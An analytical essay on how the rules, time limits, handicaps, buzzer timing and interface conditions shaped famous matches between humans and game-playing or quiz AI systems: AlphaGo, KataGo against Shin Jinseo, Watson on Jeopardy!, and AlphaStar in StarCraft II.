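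With more time, the program can run more simulations, which makes the averages more reliable and helps it find good moves that at first seemed unlikely. Extra processors have much the same effect because they run more simulations per second. The *Nature* paper compares a version of AlphaGo that ran on a single machine, with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), with a distributed version that spread the search across many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in total. At about five seconds a move, the distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

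That is a clear advantage, but a modest return on 22 times as many GPUs. On the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected winning rates, 77% corresponds to about 210 points. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank, and Go players traditionally treat one amateur rank as worth one handicap stone. So the extra machines bought AlphaGo something like a single stone. (A gap between two versions of the same program may not carry over exactly to human opponents.)

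Some of AlphaGo's strength doesn't depend on the clock. DeepMind had one of its policy networks play without any search, picking moves according to the network's probabilities. The network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which was running 100,000 simulations a move. A time limit on such a system reduces how much it can search but doesn't make the policy network's move probabilities any worse.

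### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won the formal games 5–0, but the score was closer in a set of faster informal games. This seems to conflict with the common belief that short time limits favour machines. However, a faster pace also reduces the number of simulations, and a few informal games can't show which effect was larger. The difference was big enough that Google DeepMind (2016), while preparing its announcement of the next match, expected reporters to ask Lee Sedol whether the time limits would suit him.

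Lee, whom DeepMind described as the best player of the past decade, met AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) lists the terms as five even games under Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5 points, $1 million for the winner, and two hours per side in each game, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. A player in overtime loses a period only by taking more than a minute over a move, so one who always moves in time can play on indefinitely.

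AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. At the end of game 1, Lee had almost 30 minutes left, while AlphaGo had used nearly all its time. Lee used up his two hours in every later game, and in each of the last three he also used up two overtime periods. Time trouble probably hurt him, but it can't fully explain his losses, since he was just as short of time in the game he won.

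Two moves became famous, and both illustrate how the search works. In game 2, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) calls it the apparent turning point and a move that no human would play. A network trained to predict human moves would presumably have rated it improbable, so AlphaGo would have had to find its value through search.

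In game 4, Lee found the improbable move. AlphaGo was doing well until move 78, when it replied to Lee with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told BBC radio that the program had given Lee's move a very low probability. By the formula above, a tiny P means a tiny bonus, so the search would have run few simulations of what followed. AlphaGo then played several strange moves that lost points, and eventually resigned. Hassabis said the team would investigate what had gone wrong once back in London. More computing power might have caught the move, but only if the search had used enough of it on a line that the policy network had almost ruled out.

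### What Lee could fairly complain about

DeepMind expected disputes over the terms. The questions it prepared for included who had set the rules, whether they favoured AlphaGo, and whether Chinese rules put Lee at a disadvantage. The list does not include answers. Lee had little reason to complain about the Chinese rules. Korean events normally set komi at 6.5, one point lower than in this match, and none of his losses was close enough for that point to matter. He was more than ten points behind when he resigned game 2, and about two and a half points short in game 5, his closest loss.

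He had a better case about preparation. According to three computing scientists at the University of Alberta, where two of AlphaGo's lead designers had studied, Lee had only ten early AlphaGo games to analyse. IBM had given Kasparov none, but Lee's ten may have done him more harm than good, because they were five months old and AlphaGo had kept training since. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean national team, looked at the Fan Hui games and said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo had stayed at that level, but that no outsider could tell how far it had improved. The British Go Association's report notes that AlphaGo had played fairly calmly against Fan but started a fight early in its first game against Lee. Lee later admitted that he had underestimated it in that game.

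Critics also objected to the distributed hardware, which made it look as if Lee was playing against a huge number of computers. Hassabis reinforced this impression after game 3, when he marvelled that Lee could keep up with a program that evaluates 10,000 positions a second. But DeepMind's own figures suggest that the objection is weaker than it sounds. The single-machine version would still have won about 23% of its games against the distributed version, and it was already far ahead of every other Go program. Lee might have won another game or two against it, but the extra processors are unlikely to account for the 4–1 score.

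No rule could resolve the third complaint, that a program doesn't tire or feel pressure. Lee said the pressure had been too much for him in game 3. He also listens to his opponents' breathing, and said its absence made AlphaGo harder to play. The schedule included rest days after the second and fourth games, but they couldn't help with that.

### Ke Jie, and why an even match leaves the gap unknown

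DeepMind's next match dealt with part of this, whether or not the company meant it to. AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. It had played 60 online games against professionals that January and won them all, so Ke could study those games before the match. The online games had allowed at most a minute a move, which the Alberta scientists thought too little for a human in an unfamiliar position, but Ke had hours in Wuzhen.

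Ke Jie lost 3–0 despite having better preparation and a longer clock than Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo had also become stronger since the Seoul match, so the result doesn't show how much either advantage would have helped Lee.

Neither match established how far ahead the machine was. Lee said after his defeat that he did not feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him, and a score of 4–1 with one narrow loss did not rule that out. The margins don't help much. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, explains that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and played safe once it was ahead. Such a program will give up twenty points if doing so makes a half-point win more certain, so the half-point margin in the closest of Ke's three games is weak evidence that the players were nearly equal.

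DeepMind had run into the same difficulty when it tested AlphaGo against other software. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 even games, which showed that the other programs were much weaker but not by how much. So the team gave AlphaGo's opponents four handicap stones. AlphaGo then won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The handicap games revealed differences in strength among the three programs that the even games had hidden.

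### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Nobody tried this publicly with a top human player and serious prize money until July 2026. The Korea Economic Daily's media group staged the match to mark ten years since Lee's, and the Korea Baduk Association, the country's professional Go body, ran it. The program was KataGo, which the American researcher David Wu created and Korean professionals use for training. According to *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), someone had proposed a game against AlphaGo when Hassabis visited Korea that April, but Google opposed it.

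Shin, the world number one, said beforehand that beating AI on even terms was now impossible. He thought three stones would favour him and two would give him a chance, so he chose two. His claim about even games holds for ordinary play, but *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) cites programs that beat KataGo on even terms by exploiting specific weaknesses, and in 2023 a human amateur did the same without a computer's help during play.

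The other terms also favored Shin. He had five hours a game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, which gave it about 48 minutes in a 290-move game. KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking; doing so would have given it up to five more hours. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model sold for gaming.

Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group of stones. Professionals normally resign once a game is hopeless, as Lee did when he was two and a half points behind. The rule kept Shin playing and made it more likely that a game would end with a counted score.

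All three games went ahead regardless of the score, and Shin received 50 million won for each game plus another 50 million for each win. Few people expected him to earn much in bonuses. He had beaten KataGo in practice with three stones, but never with two. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals when it gives them two stones.

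In game 1, KataGo's second stone, the third move of the game, approached Shin's corner from an odd distance. Shin said that his preparation was worthless from that point and that he had felt like asking for a restart. Morse interprets the interview to mean that Shin took the odd move as a sign that KataGo would be setting traps for him. Shin then played too defensively, and later too aggressively to make up for it. A small slip at move 90 forced him to attack a group in the centre that he could not kill, and he resigned after 245 moves. Despite five hours on the clock, the program had unsettled Shin much as Deep Blue unsettled Kasparov in 1997.

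For game 2, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He steered the game into the "flying knife", one of the longest standard corner sequences that Go players memorise. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that this filled a large part of the board early, while his lead was intact. Morse adds that Shin had learned the correct answers from KataGo. The program evaluates each position afresh and cannot allow for an opponent who has memorised the sequence, so it treated the corner as a complicated fight in which a weaker player would probably go wrong. In the middle of the game, Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he recovered and won by 4½ points after nearly five hours.

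Game 3 was calmer. 观察者网 reports that the computer evaluation had Shin 18½ points ahead at the start, with a 99% chance of winning. Such estimates assume that both sides will play about as well as the program does, but players who began with the same advantage had usually lost to programs. Shin built a large framework in the centre, attacked at move 80 and won by 11½ points.

### Which headlines mentioned the stones

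PC Gamer's headline about Shin's win omits the handicap stones and calls the contest a "3-hour match", although the second game alone took almost five hours.

Some Korean and Chinese headlines mentioned the handicap and others did not. After game 2, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) and *신진서, AI 카타고에 2점 접바둑 승리, 기신전 승부 원점...카타고 첫 패* (한, 2026) both included the two stones. Two days later, 한's headline on the deciding game, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, mentioned a comeback and human hope but not the handicap. In Hong Kong, 信報's headline, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), included the prize money, but the stones appeared only in the article's text.

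Leaving out the handicap stones can mislead in either direction. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported Shin's loss in game 1 under a headline about the wall that even he could not get over. KataGo had given the best player in the world a large head start and still won, which AlphaGo never attempted in public. If the stones aren't mentioned, the loss reads like a repeat of Lee's defeat.

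### What the match measured

An even match tests which player is stronger, and by 2026 everyone involved knew it was the AI. Organisers can use a handicap match to find out how much stronger it is. They give the human an advantage of known size, and if the result is roughly level, the handicap is an estimate of the gap.

Lantz describes the two-stone handicap as only a slight advantage, about one extra move. Morse's figures suggest it is considerably larger. Black gets the extra move, and White's komi also drops from 7½ points to half a point, which Morse values together at 18 to 18½ points. Subtracting Shin's winning margin from that head start roughly shows how many points KataGo made up in each game.

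| Game | Moves | Result | Ground KataGo made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | The whole head start |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4½ | About 14 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11½ | About 7 points |

Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* makes almost the same calculation and concludes that the gap depends on style and shrinks when the human avoids fights. That may be true, but the article also says that three games are far too few to test it. Morse points out that a seven-point deficit is about equal to komi, so game 3 taken literally would mean that Shin could match the AI as Black with no handicap stones and no komi. He rejects that as "absurd".

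He is right to be suspicious of the margins, because they partly reflect how each side handled the lead. A player who is ahead gives up points for safety, and a program that is far behind needs to gamble. According to Live in the Future, Shin told the Korea Economic Daily that AI's weakness is being "too perfect", because it doesn't try long shots even when it is losing. The handicap is the better measure. Shin expected to be the favourite with three stones, had never won with two in practice, and then won two of three games with two in the match. This evidence suggests a gap of about two stones under these conditions, perhaps a little more.

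Several of these conditions held KataGo back, though the 20-second limit may have mattered least. Morse thought Shin calculated better in all three games, and that KataGo was better at judging which of several good-looking positions was best. If he was right, KataGo's main strength was a skill that needs little time, as it was for the policy network that beat Pachi without searching.

The program's settings probably mattered more. KataGo has a handicap mode, which its developers trained by having a copy that runs many simulations play one that runs few. The stronger copy learned to make aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to punish. Morse suspects that the organisers turned this mode down somewhat for the match, which would explain why KataGo played so calmly in game 3. But he is guessing from the moves, and the strange opening in game 1 had looked to him like the same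 mode at full strength.

The sponsors plan to hold the match every year, and Morse has heard that they want to make KataGo gradually harder to beat. In 2027 it may play with the handicap mode on and calculate during Shin's turns, while he keeps his two stones.

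## The buzzer in Watson's Jeopardy! match

The time limits in the Go matches ran from seconds to hours. IBM staged its next big contest after Deep Blue on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the dispute was over thousandths of a second in buzzer timing.

IBM's entrant was Watson, a question-answering system that David Ferrucci's team built over four years. In January 2011 it played Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. The match combined the winnings from two games, which were broadcast over three evenings in February. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. The margin is less decisive than it looks, because on most clues only the contestant who presses a button first may answer, and Watson could press faster and more consistently than any human.

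### One clue from start to finish

A game has two main rounds of 30 clues each. The contestant who gave the last correct answer normally chooses the next clue, and the host reads it aloud. The first contestant to press the buzzer after the host finishes may answer. A correct answer earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one costs the same amount and gives the other contestants a chance to answer.

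Watson could neither see nor hear. *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* (Gondek, 2010) explains that it received each clue as a text message when the clue appeared on the board. While the host, Alex Trebek, read the clue aloud, Watson searched its stored documents for possible answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct. In most situations, it tried to answer if its best candidate scored above about 50% (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013, *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*). At 50%, a player neither gains nor loses on average by answering, but a strong opponent who gets the clue instead will probably gain, so it is better to press the buzzer.

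When Trebek finished reading a clue, a member of the show's staff switched on a light to show contestants that their buttons were live. Watson received an electronic signal at the same instant. If it had a good enough answer by then, it triggered a mechanical thumb mounted on a standard *Jeopardy!* button. Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that Watson could press the button as little as 10 milliseconds after the signal when it was highly confident. It took longer when it was less sure.

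A contestant who presses before the light comes on cannot press again for about a quarter of a second, which is usually enough to lose the clue. Waiting for the light is hardly better, because people take around a fifth of a second to react to it. The best players therefore listen to the rhythm of the host's voice and try to press just as the light comes on. Watson pressed only in response to the signal, so it never pressed early.

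*Ed Toutant Report on Watson Jeopardy! Visit* describes the former contestant's visit to the project in September 2010. Players typically need several clues to learn to time their presses to the light, so Toutant expected Watson's advantage to be largest at the start of a game and suggested that it pick the high-value clues first. He was also surprised that Watson answered as soon as the host called on it, although contestants have about five seconds to answer. Jennings was famous for pressing when he felt sure the answer was somewhere in his memory, then using those seconds to recall it.

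### What IBM and the producers agreed

The show's producers were intrigued when IBM first approached them but worried that the match would look like a stunt or gimmick, according to executive producer Harry Friedman in *IBM Watson computer beats Jeopardy pros*. IBM worried that if the writers knew they were writing for a machine, they could fill the board with the kinds of clues it handled worst. The two sides settled this by having a third party pick clues at random from games the show had written but never broadcast.

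Random selection kept writers from targeting a contestant, but the clues could still favor one side by chance. Rutter thought the categories on the second evening suited Watson because they had more concrete facts and fewer abstract or very short clues.

The producers' main worry was the buzzer. Watson originally signalled electronically, and they asked that it physically press a button, as human contestants had to. An IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the show wanted the game to be "as fair as possible". Disagreements between IBM and the producers became so serious in May 2010 that the match was nearly cancelled, according to Stephen Baker, a journalist who followed the project for a book.

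The mechanical thumb was a smaller concession than it looked. It made Watson press the buzzer as the humans did, but this added only a few milliseconds, and Watson kept the direct electronic signal that gave it most of its speed. In Canaan and colleagues' terms, the producers had addressed output fairness but not input fairness. Replacing the signal with a camera pointed at the light would have done little to even the race, since a light sensor also reacts far faster than a person. Only a deliberate delay or a different rule could have made it close.

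The rest of the input arrangements seem reasonable. The show left out audio and video clues, as it does for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. Watson received the text no earlier than the humans could read it, and it had no internet connection. It also couldn't hear the other contestants, which sometimes put it at a disadvantage. In the first game, Jennings wrongly answered "the 1920s" to one clue, and Watson then gave the same answer.

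The show's production company also helped with more than a hundred practice games. It supplied the real game-control system and unaired episodes, and it recruited the first opponents, none of whom had appeared on more than three shows. Watson did not play former champions until autumn 2010. It therefore had to beat a range of players before it faced the best two, a stage that Deep Blue had skipped. Rutter could watch videos of some practice games, whereas Kasparov had received none of Deep Blue's.

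IBM still had a home advantage. Watson was too big to move, so the producers recorded the match at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in front of the company's executives and clients. In the Aventine podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!*, Jennings recalls a Watson logo on the studio floor and the "ominous clicking" of Watson's mechanical thumb beside him.

### Whether the humans had the advantage

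In its defence, IBM said that humans could beat Watson to the buzzer and sometimes did. Gondek pointed out two months before the broadcast that a player who anticipates the light perfectly presses with no delay, which is faster than Watson could react. Afterwards, some IBM researchers went further and said that this gave the humans the advantage. Ferrucci told Markoff that Watson slowed down when its confidence was low: "It sort of wants to get beaten when it doesn't have high confidence."

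Slowing down when it was less confident was a weak concession by Watson, because it mainly gave up the clues on which it was most likely to lose money. It still buzzed at full speed when it was confident, which was when a clue was worth the most to it.

Rutter disputed that the humans had the edge. Interviewed in *Hot-Buzzer Topic* (Kawamoto, 2011), he called IBM's comments technically true "but highly misleading". He said that a person can rarely press exactly as the light comes on, and that one who tries to will often press too early and be locked out. Jennings made the same complaint in a newspaper column, where he wrote that if Watson knows the answer, "it makes the perfect buzz". On the night of the last broadcast, neither man had been willing to say that the advantage was necessarily unfair. Rutter mentioned that he had beaten Watson to the button "a couple of times", which is consistent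 with his later objection because he never claimed that it was impossible.

A small calculation shows why it was so hard. To beat Watson at its fastest, a human press has to land in the 10 milliseconds after the light. Suppose that a player aims for the light and that the presses scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. About 8% of them will land in the gap, and half will be too early. A player with twice that precision would still succeed only about 16% of the time. (The 50 milliseconds is an illustration; nobody seems to have published measurements for Jennings or Rutter.)

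dreeves (2011), in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, a blog post from the night the match ended, accepts that each side had an advantage: Watson reacted faster, and the humans could hear Trebek and time their presses. But it would be "quite a coincidence" if the two had cancelled out. The post proposes treating all presses within the first fraction of a second as a tie and picking the winner at random. Its simpler alternative is to drop the lockout and count an early press as if it came exactly on time. That would probably need the random draw as well, since everyone with an answer, including Watson, would then press early.

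IBM presented the match as a test of whether a machine could understand and answer questions in ordinary language. Differences in buzzer speed obscure the result of that test, so a random draw would have suited it better. Timing is part of *Jeopardy!*, and champions practise it. It had helped Jennings and Rutter beat other people. That would be a good reason to keep the buzzer if the match had been meant to find the best *Jeopardy!* contestant.

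### The practice games

Most of the evidence about how good Watson was comes from practice games. Tesauro and colleagues report two series of them, which IBM held in a replica of the studio with real *Jeopardy!* buttons and paid opponents.

| | First series, October 2009 to March 2010 | Second series, autumn 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Ordinary contestants | Finalists and semi-finalists of the Tournament of Champions |
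| Games | 73 | 55 |
| Watson first | 47 (64.4%) | 39 (70.9%) |
| Watson second | 15 | 8 |
| Watson third | 11 | 8 |
| Watson's buzzability | About 80% | About 73% |

Buzzability is IBM's term for the probability that a given player wins the buzzer when several players press it. Three equally quick players would each have a buzzability of 33%. IBM estimated Watson's at 70% against two "grand champions", meaning players of Jennings's and Rutter's class. That figure must be partly a guess, because Watson had not played a series of games against people that good.

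Watson won more often in the second series, against stronger opponents and with a smaller advantage on the buzzer, so better timing can't explain the improvement. Between the two series, the team had improved Watson's answers and added most of the betting and clue-selection methods that Watson later used on television.

A practice round against Jennings and Rutter on 13 January, the day before the match, came closer to isolating the buzzer's effect, though it lasted only about five minutes. According to Inside Science, nobody gave a wrong answer, and Watson finished with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400 and Rutter's $1,200. With no mistakes, the scores depended entirely on who got to answer which clues.

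### Separating the answers from the timing

If all three contestants press on 30 clues, a buzzability of 70% means that Watson gets to answer 21 of them and the two champions share the other nine. In an equal race each contestant would get ten, so the buzzer alone more than doubles Watson's opportunities to earn money on such clues.

Tesauro and colleagues used about 3,000 past episodes to estimate how often human contestants try to answer a clue and how often they are right when they get the chance. An average contestant tries to answer 61% of clues and is right 87% of the time. For the hundred best players the figures are 80% and 89%, and for the ten best they are 85.5% and 91.5%. The attempt rates come from a statistical model, because the records show who answered each clue but not who else tried to buzz in.

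The paper gives no such figures for Watson, but the second practice series allows a rough estimate. Watson chose the next clue 50% of the time in those games. A correct answer brings the right to choose, so Watson must have given about half of the correct answers. A machine with Watson's 73% buzzability that had answers as often as the champions, and was as accurate, should have given about 58% of them. Watson's share fits a machine that tried to answer about 68% of clues with the champions' precision. Watson probably had a good answer less often than its opponents, though more often than an average contestant.

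The next table applies this to 30 ordinary clues against two grand champions, counting only the first answer to each clue. It assumes that the players' attempts are independent and that the two humans are equally quick. Watson then wins 70% of three-way races and each human wins 15%, so against only one of them Watson would win 70 times out of 85, or 82%.

| Assumed strength of Watson's answers | Correct answers with its real buzzer | Correct answers in an equal race |
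|---|---|---|
| Average contestant (tries 61%, right 87%) | Watson 12, each champion 7 | Watson 6, each champion 10 |
| Estimate from practice (tries 68%, right 89%) | Watson 13, each champion 7 | Watson 7, each champion 10 |
| Grand champion (tries 85.5%, right 91.5%) | Watson 17, each champion 5 | Watson 9, each champion 9 |

On the middle estimate, Watson got nearly half of its correct answers by winning buzzer races that a human as quick as its opponents would have lost. If all three had been equally fast on the buzzer, Watson would have answered fewer clues correctly than either champion. With Watson's buzzer speed, even a machine that answered only as well as an average contestant would have beaten both champions on ordinary clues. IBM's simulations of the televised match imply a slightly stronger Watson that tried to answer roughly three-quarters of clues, but it too would have trailed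 without its buzzer advantage.

Watson's answers mattered too, because a fast buzzer helps only a player who can answer correctly. When Ferrucci first tested a system on 500 old clues in 2006, it got about 15% right. If that system had won every race to the buzzer, it would still have answered only four or five clues in 30 correctly. The value of fast timing depends on the accuracy of the answers, and vice versa, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

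Watson's answers clearly mattered in one round of the televised match. In the second round of the first game, Markoff reported, Watson beat the others to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues, though the count may include two clues that involve no race. However fast it buzzed, Watson could not have done this without an answer worth giving on about 80% of the board, which is close to the rate of the ten best human players. But this was Watson's best round, and Rutter thought that evening's categories favoured it, so the result is little evidence of Watson's usual level.

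In an interview quoted in *What is the future* (2011), Jennings also complained that two strong humans against one machine was "the worst of both worlds". He said he would have preferred to face Watson alone, or with a poor player in the third seat. On the same assumptions as in the table, removing Rutter would raise Jennings's correct answers from about seven to about ten in 30, but it would also raise Watson's from 13 to 15. Jennings was right that Rutter took clues from him, though he would probably still have lost to Watson.

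### What the betting added

Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles, which involve no buzzer. Only the player who picks the clue may answer it, after betting some or all of their winnings. The show hides Daily Doubles mostly in the lower rows of the board, where clues are worth more. Watson estimated their locations from their positions in past episodes and updated the estimate after every clue. This usually led it to pick high-value clues early, as Toutant had recommended for a different reason.

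To choose a bet, Watson compared the possible outcomes with the formula

E(bet) = p × V(S + bet) + (1 − p) × V(S − bet)

where p is the probability that it will answer correctly, S is its current score, and V is its estimated chance of winning the game from the resulting score. The team then lowered bets that risked too much. In one practice game Watson had $11,000, its opponents had $4,200 each, and it put p at 75%. The formula alone recommended a bet of about $9,300, and after the adjustment Watson bet $6,700. Human contestants who are in the lead bet about $2,600 on average on the last Daily Double, roughly half of what IBM's analysis recommends.

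In simulations, Watson won 50% of the time with simple rules for betting and choosing clues, and 70% with its full strategies. Both figures include its fast buzzer. A player no better than the other two would win about a third of the time, so Watson's speed and answers together gave it a clear edge, and its full strategies added about 20 percentage points. The team gives no figure for Watson with an ordinary buzzer, which would have been the most useful number in this dispute. dreeves also objects to Watson's hunt for Daily Doubles, since knowing where the producers tend to hide them has nothing to do with answering questions, and suggests placing them at random.

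Careful betting also limited the damage from Watson's most famous mistake. The final clue of the first game asked for a U.S. city, and Watson answered "Toronto" but lost only $947. Contestants bet on that clue after seeing only its category, and Watson tended to have unusually low confidence in the U.S. cities category.

Watson's win was less certain than the final scores suggest. Ferrucci told Aventine that he had put Watson's chance of losing at 25 to 28%, and that Watson secured the match only at the last Daily Double. Watson found that clue in the second game, when Jennings had about $17,000 and Watson about $15,000. If Jennings had found it first, bet everything and answered correctly, and then doubled his score again on the final clue, he would have reached $68,000, or $72,800 with his winnings from the first game. Watson had about $51,000 over the two games at that point, so it would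 have needed a large, successful bet of its own to win.

IBM soon retired Watson from quiz shows and turned to selling the technology. Nobody staged a rematch in which a random draw settled close buzzer presses, so the estimate that Watson would have trailed both champions if all three had an equal chance at the buzzer remains untested.

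## What the machine sees and how fast it acts: AlphaStar

In *Jeopardy!*, speed mattered only for an instant on each clue. StarCraft II has no turns, so a faster player can gain an advantage at any point in the game. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals. DeepMind attributed the wins to AlphaStar's decisions, but many players thought it had won because it could see more of the map than a human and control its army faster and more precisely.

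### What players do and see

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game made by the American company Blizzard. Professional matches are between two players, who each pick one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. Most professionals specialise in one because the three play so differently. A player begins with a few workers who gather resources, then spends those resources on more workers, buildings, technology and an army to destroy the opponent's base. Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling units in battle "micro". With good enough micro, a smaller army can beat a larger one.

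Two things limit what a human player sees. The "fog of war" hides everything that the player's own units can't see, so players have to send out scouts. The monitor also shows only part of the map, and players move a "camera" to look at the rest, so someone managing a battle in one corner can't watch their base in another. AlphaStar also played under the fog of war, but in December 2018 it didn't have to move a camera to see different parts of the map.

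The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands given in a minute. Professionals average several hundred.

### Ten wins in private

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December. TLO is a Zerg specialist, but he had to play Protoss because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only for games between two Protoss players. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. The second win is much better evidence of AlphaStar's strength, because MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the results.

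The program had first learned to imitate games between humans. DeepMind then had many versions of it play each other in a league for 14 days, during which a single version could gain up to 200 years of playing time. The versions developed different strategies, and DeepMind used a different version for each game against the professionals. MaNa therefore couldn't learn his opponent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next, as he could have against a person.

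DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it announced them in a live broadcast and released the replays. A StarCraft II replay is a file that lists every command each player gave and exactly when, and anyone with the game can run it to watch the match. Critics could therefore check DeepMind's claims about AlphaStar's speed within days. The replays don't show why AlphaStar acted as it did, whereas Deep Blue's logs might have shown why it chose its moves.

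### Why average speed misleads

By DeepMind's figures, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react to what it saw. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of *effective* actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

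APM counts commands whether or not they achieve anything. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) describes playing one game normally, averaging 50 APM, and another in which he clicked and switched between units needlessly, averaging 130. He did about equally well in both. He also points out that a player who holds down a key on a suitably adjusted computer can repeat a command more than 6,000 times a minute.

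In an analysis for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, Korzekwa looked closely at AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. MaNa looks faster on both average and peak APM. He averaged 270 to AlphaStar's 180, and in their fastest five seconds he reached 615 to AlphaStar's 495.

But MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. Korzekwa guesses that he may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. In those seconds it moved its army into MaNa's base in a tight group and concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable units. It also used a special ability to lift some of MaNa's units off the ground, which disabled them. Once most of his army was dead, it sent its own units after his workers.

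DeepMind had based AlphaStar's speed limits on figures from human play. The program could average at most 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allowed 50 actions, and AlphaStar could in principle have used them all in the first second. It could also save its actions for when they mattered. If the human figures included bursts of useless commands like MaNa's, they overstated how fast people can give useful ones.

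The average reaction time of 350 milliseconds has a similar problem. AlphaStar took about a tenth of a second to compute an action and send it to the game. Most of the remaining delay was the wait between its looks at the game, which it chose itself. It could therefore react much faster than the average when it had decided to look again soon.

### Speed in combat

A fairer comparison would cover only combat, where AlphaStar was at its fastest. Korzekwa collected 15 replays of tournament games that included players known for their speed, along with the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa. From each game he took about ten five-second peaks in speed. Roughly half were the fastest at any point in the game, and the rest came strictly from combat.

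| Actions per minute over five seconds | Professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Typical peaks outside combat | 550–600 | Not measured |
| Peaks in combat | Mostly 200–350 | Above 400 on 14 occasions |
| Lowest combat peak by the winner of a game | 215 | Just under 500 |

Some of the professionals' combat peaks were higher than 350, but Korzekwa found it hard to separate fighting from other commands in those cases. The Finnish champion Serral, for example, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds while finishing two battles, but about a third of his commands came from holding down a key to produce new units. After excluding such commands, Korzekwa could not confidently say that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 APM for over five seconds on six occasions.

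Korzekwa lists several reasons for caution. Reddit users had suggested the fast players, so he may have missed faster ones. He judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert at the game. The software that counted the commands automatically left out some actions and was sometimes off by a few seconds, which matters when the periods are only five seconds long. DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals also said that AlphaStar had picked up the human habit of repeating commands unnecessarily, which would make its useful speed lower than the count. Korzekwa saw no such repetition when AlphaStar's speed peaked in combat.

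None of these problems seems large enough to close the gap between 215 and almost 500. The count also leaves out AlphaStar's precision, which would widen the gap. AlphaStar gave its commands directly, by naming a unit and a location, so it never missed with the mouse or pressed the wrong key. A professional may be able to give ten orders as quickly, but not to pick ten particular units out of a crowd without a mistake.

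Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, though he thinks this is harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics assumed. The replays support his slightly weaker claim that AlphaStar was fast enough for its speed to have influenced the match substantially. They can't show whether a slower AlphaStar would have lost, because MaNa didn't play one that December.

### The camera and the live game

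In the ten private games, AlphaStar received a list of every unit anywhere on the map that the fog did not hide, with details such as location and health. DeepMind compared this to playing with a zoomed-out view. The company also argued that the program had something like a human focus of attention, because it switched between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did.

That similarity matters little, because a human who looks away from a battle loses sight of it, while AlphaStar could act elsewhere and still know exactly what was happening in the fight. It also spent no actions on looking around. Against MaNa, it used this advantage to control units in several places at once. Viewers were especially struck by a game in which it attacked from different sides with groups of Stalkers, a type of walking soldier.

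For the broadcast on 24 January, DeepMind prepared a version that had to use a camera. It still received lists rather than an image, but only for about one screen of the map at a time, and it had to spend actions to look elsewhere. MaNa played it live and won. He found it responded badly to harassment (small raids intended to distract and wear down an opponent) and kept exploiting this.

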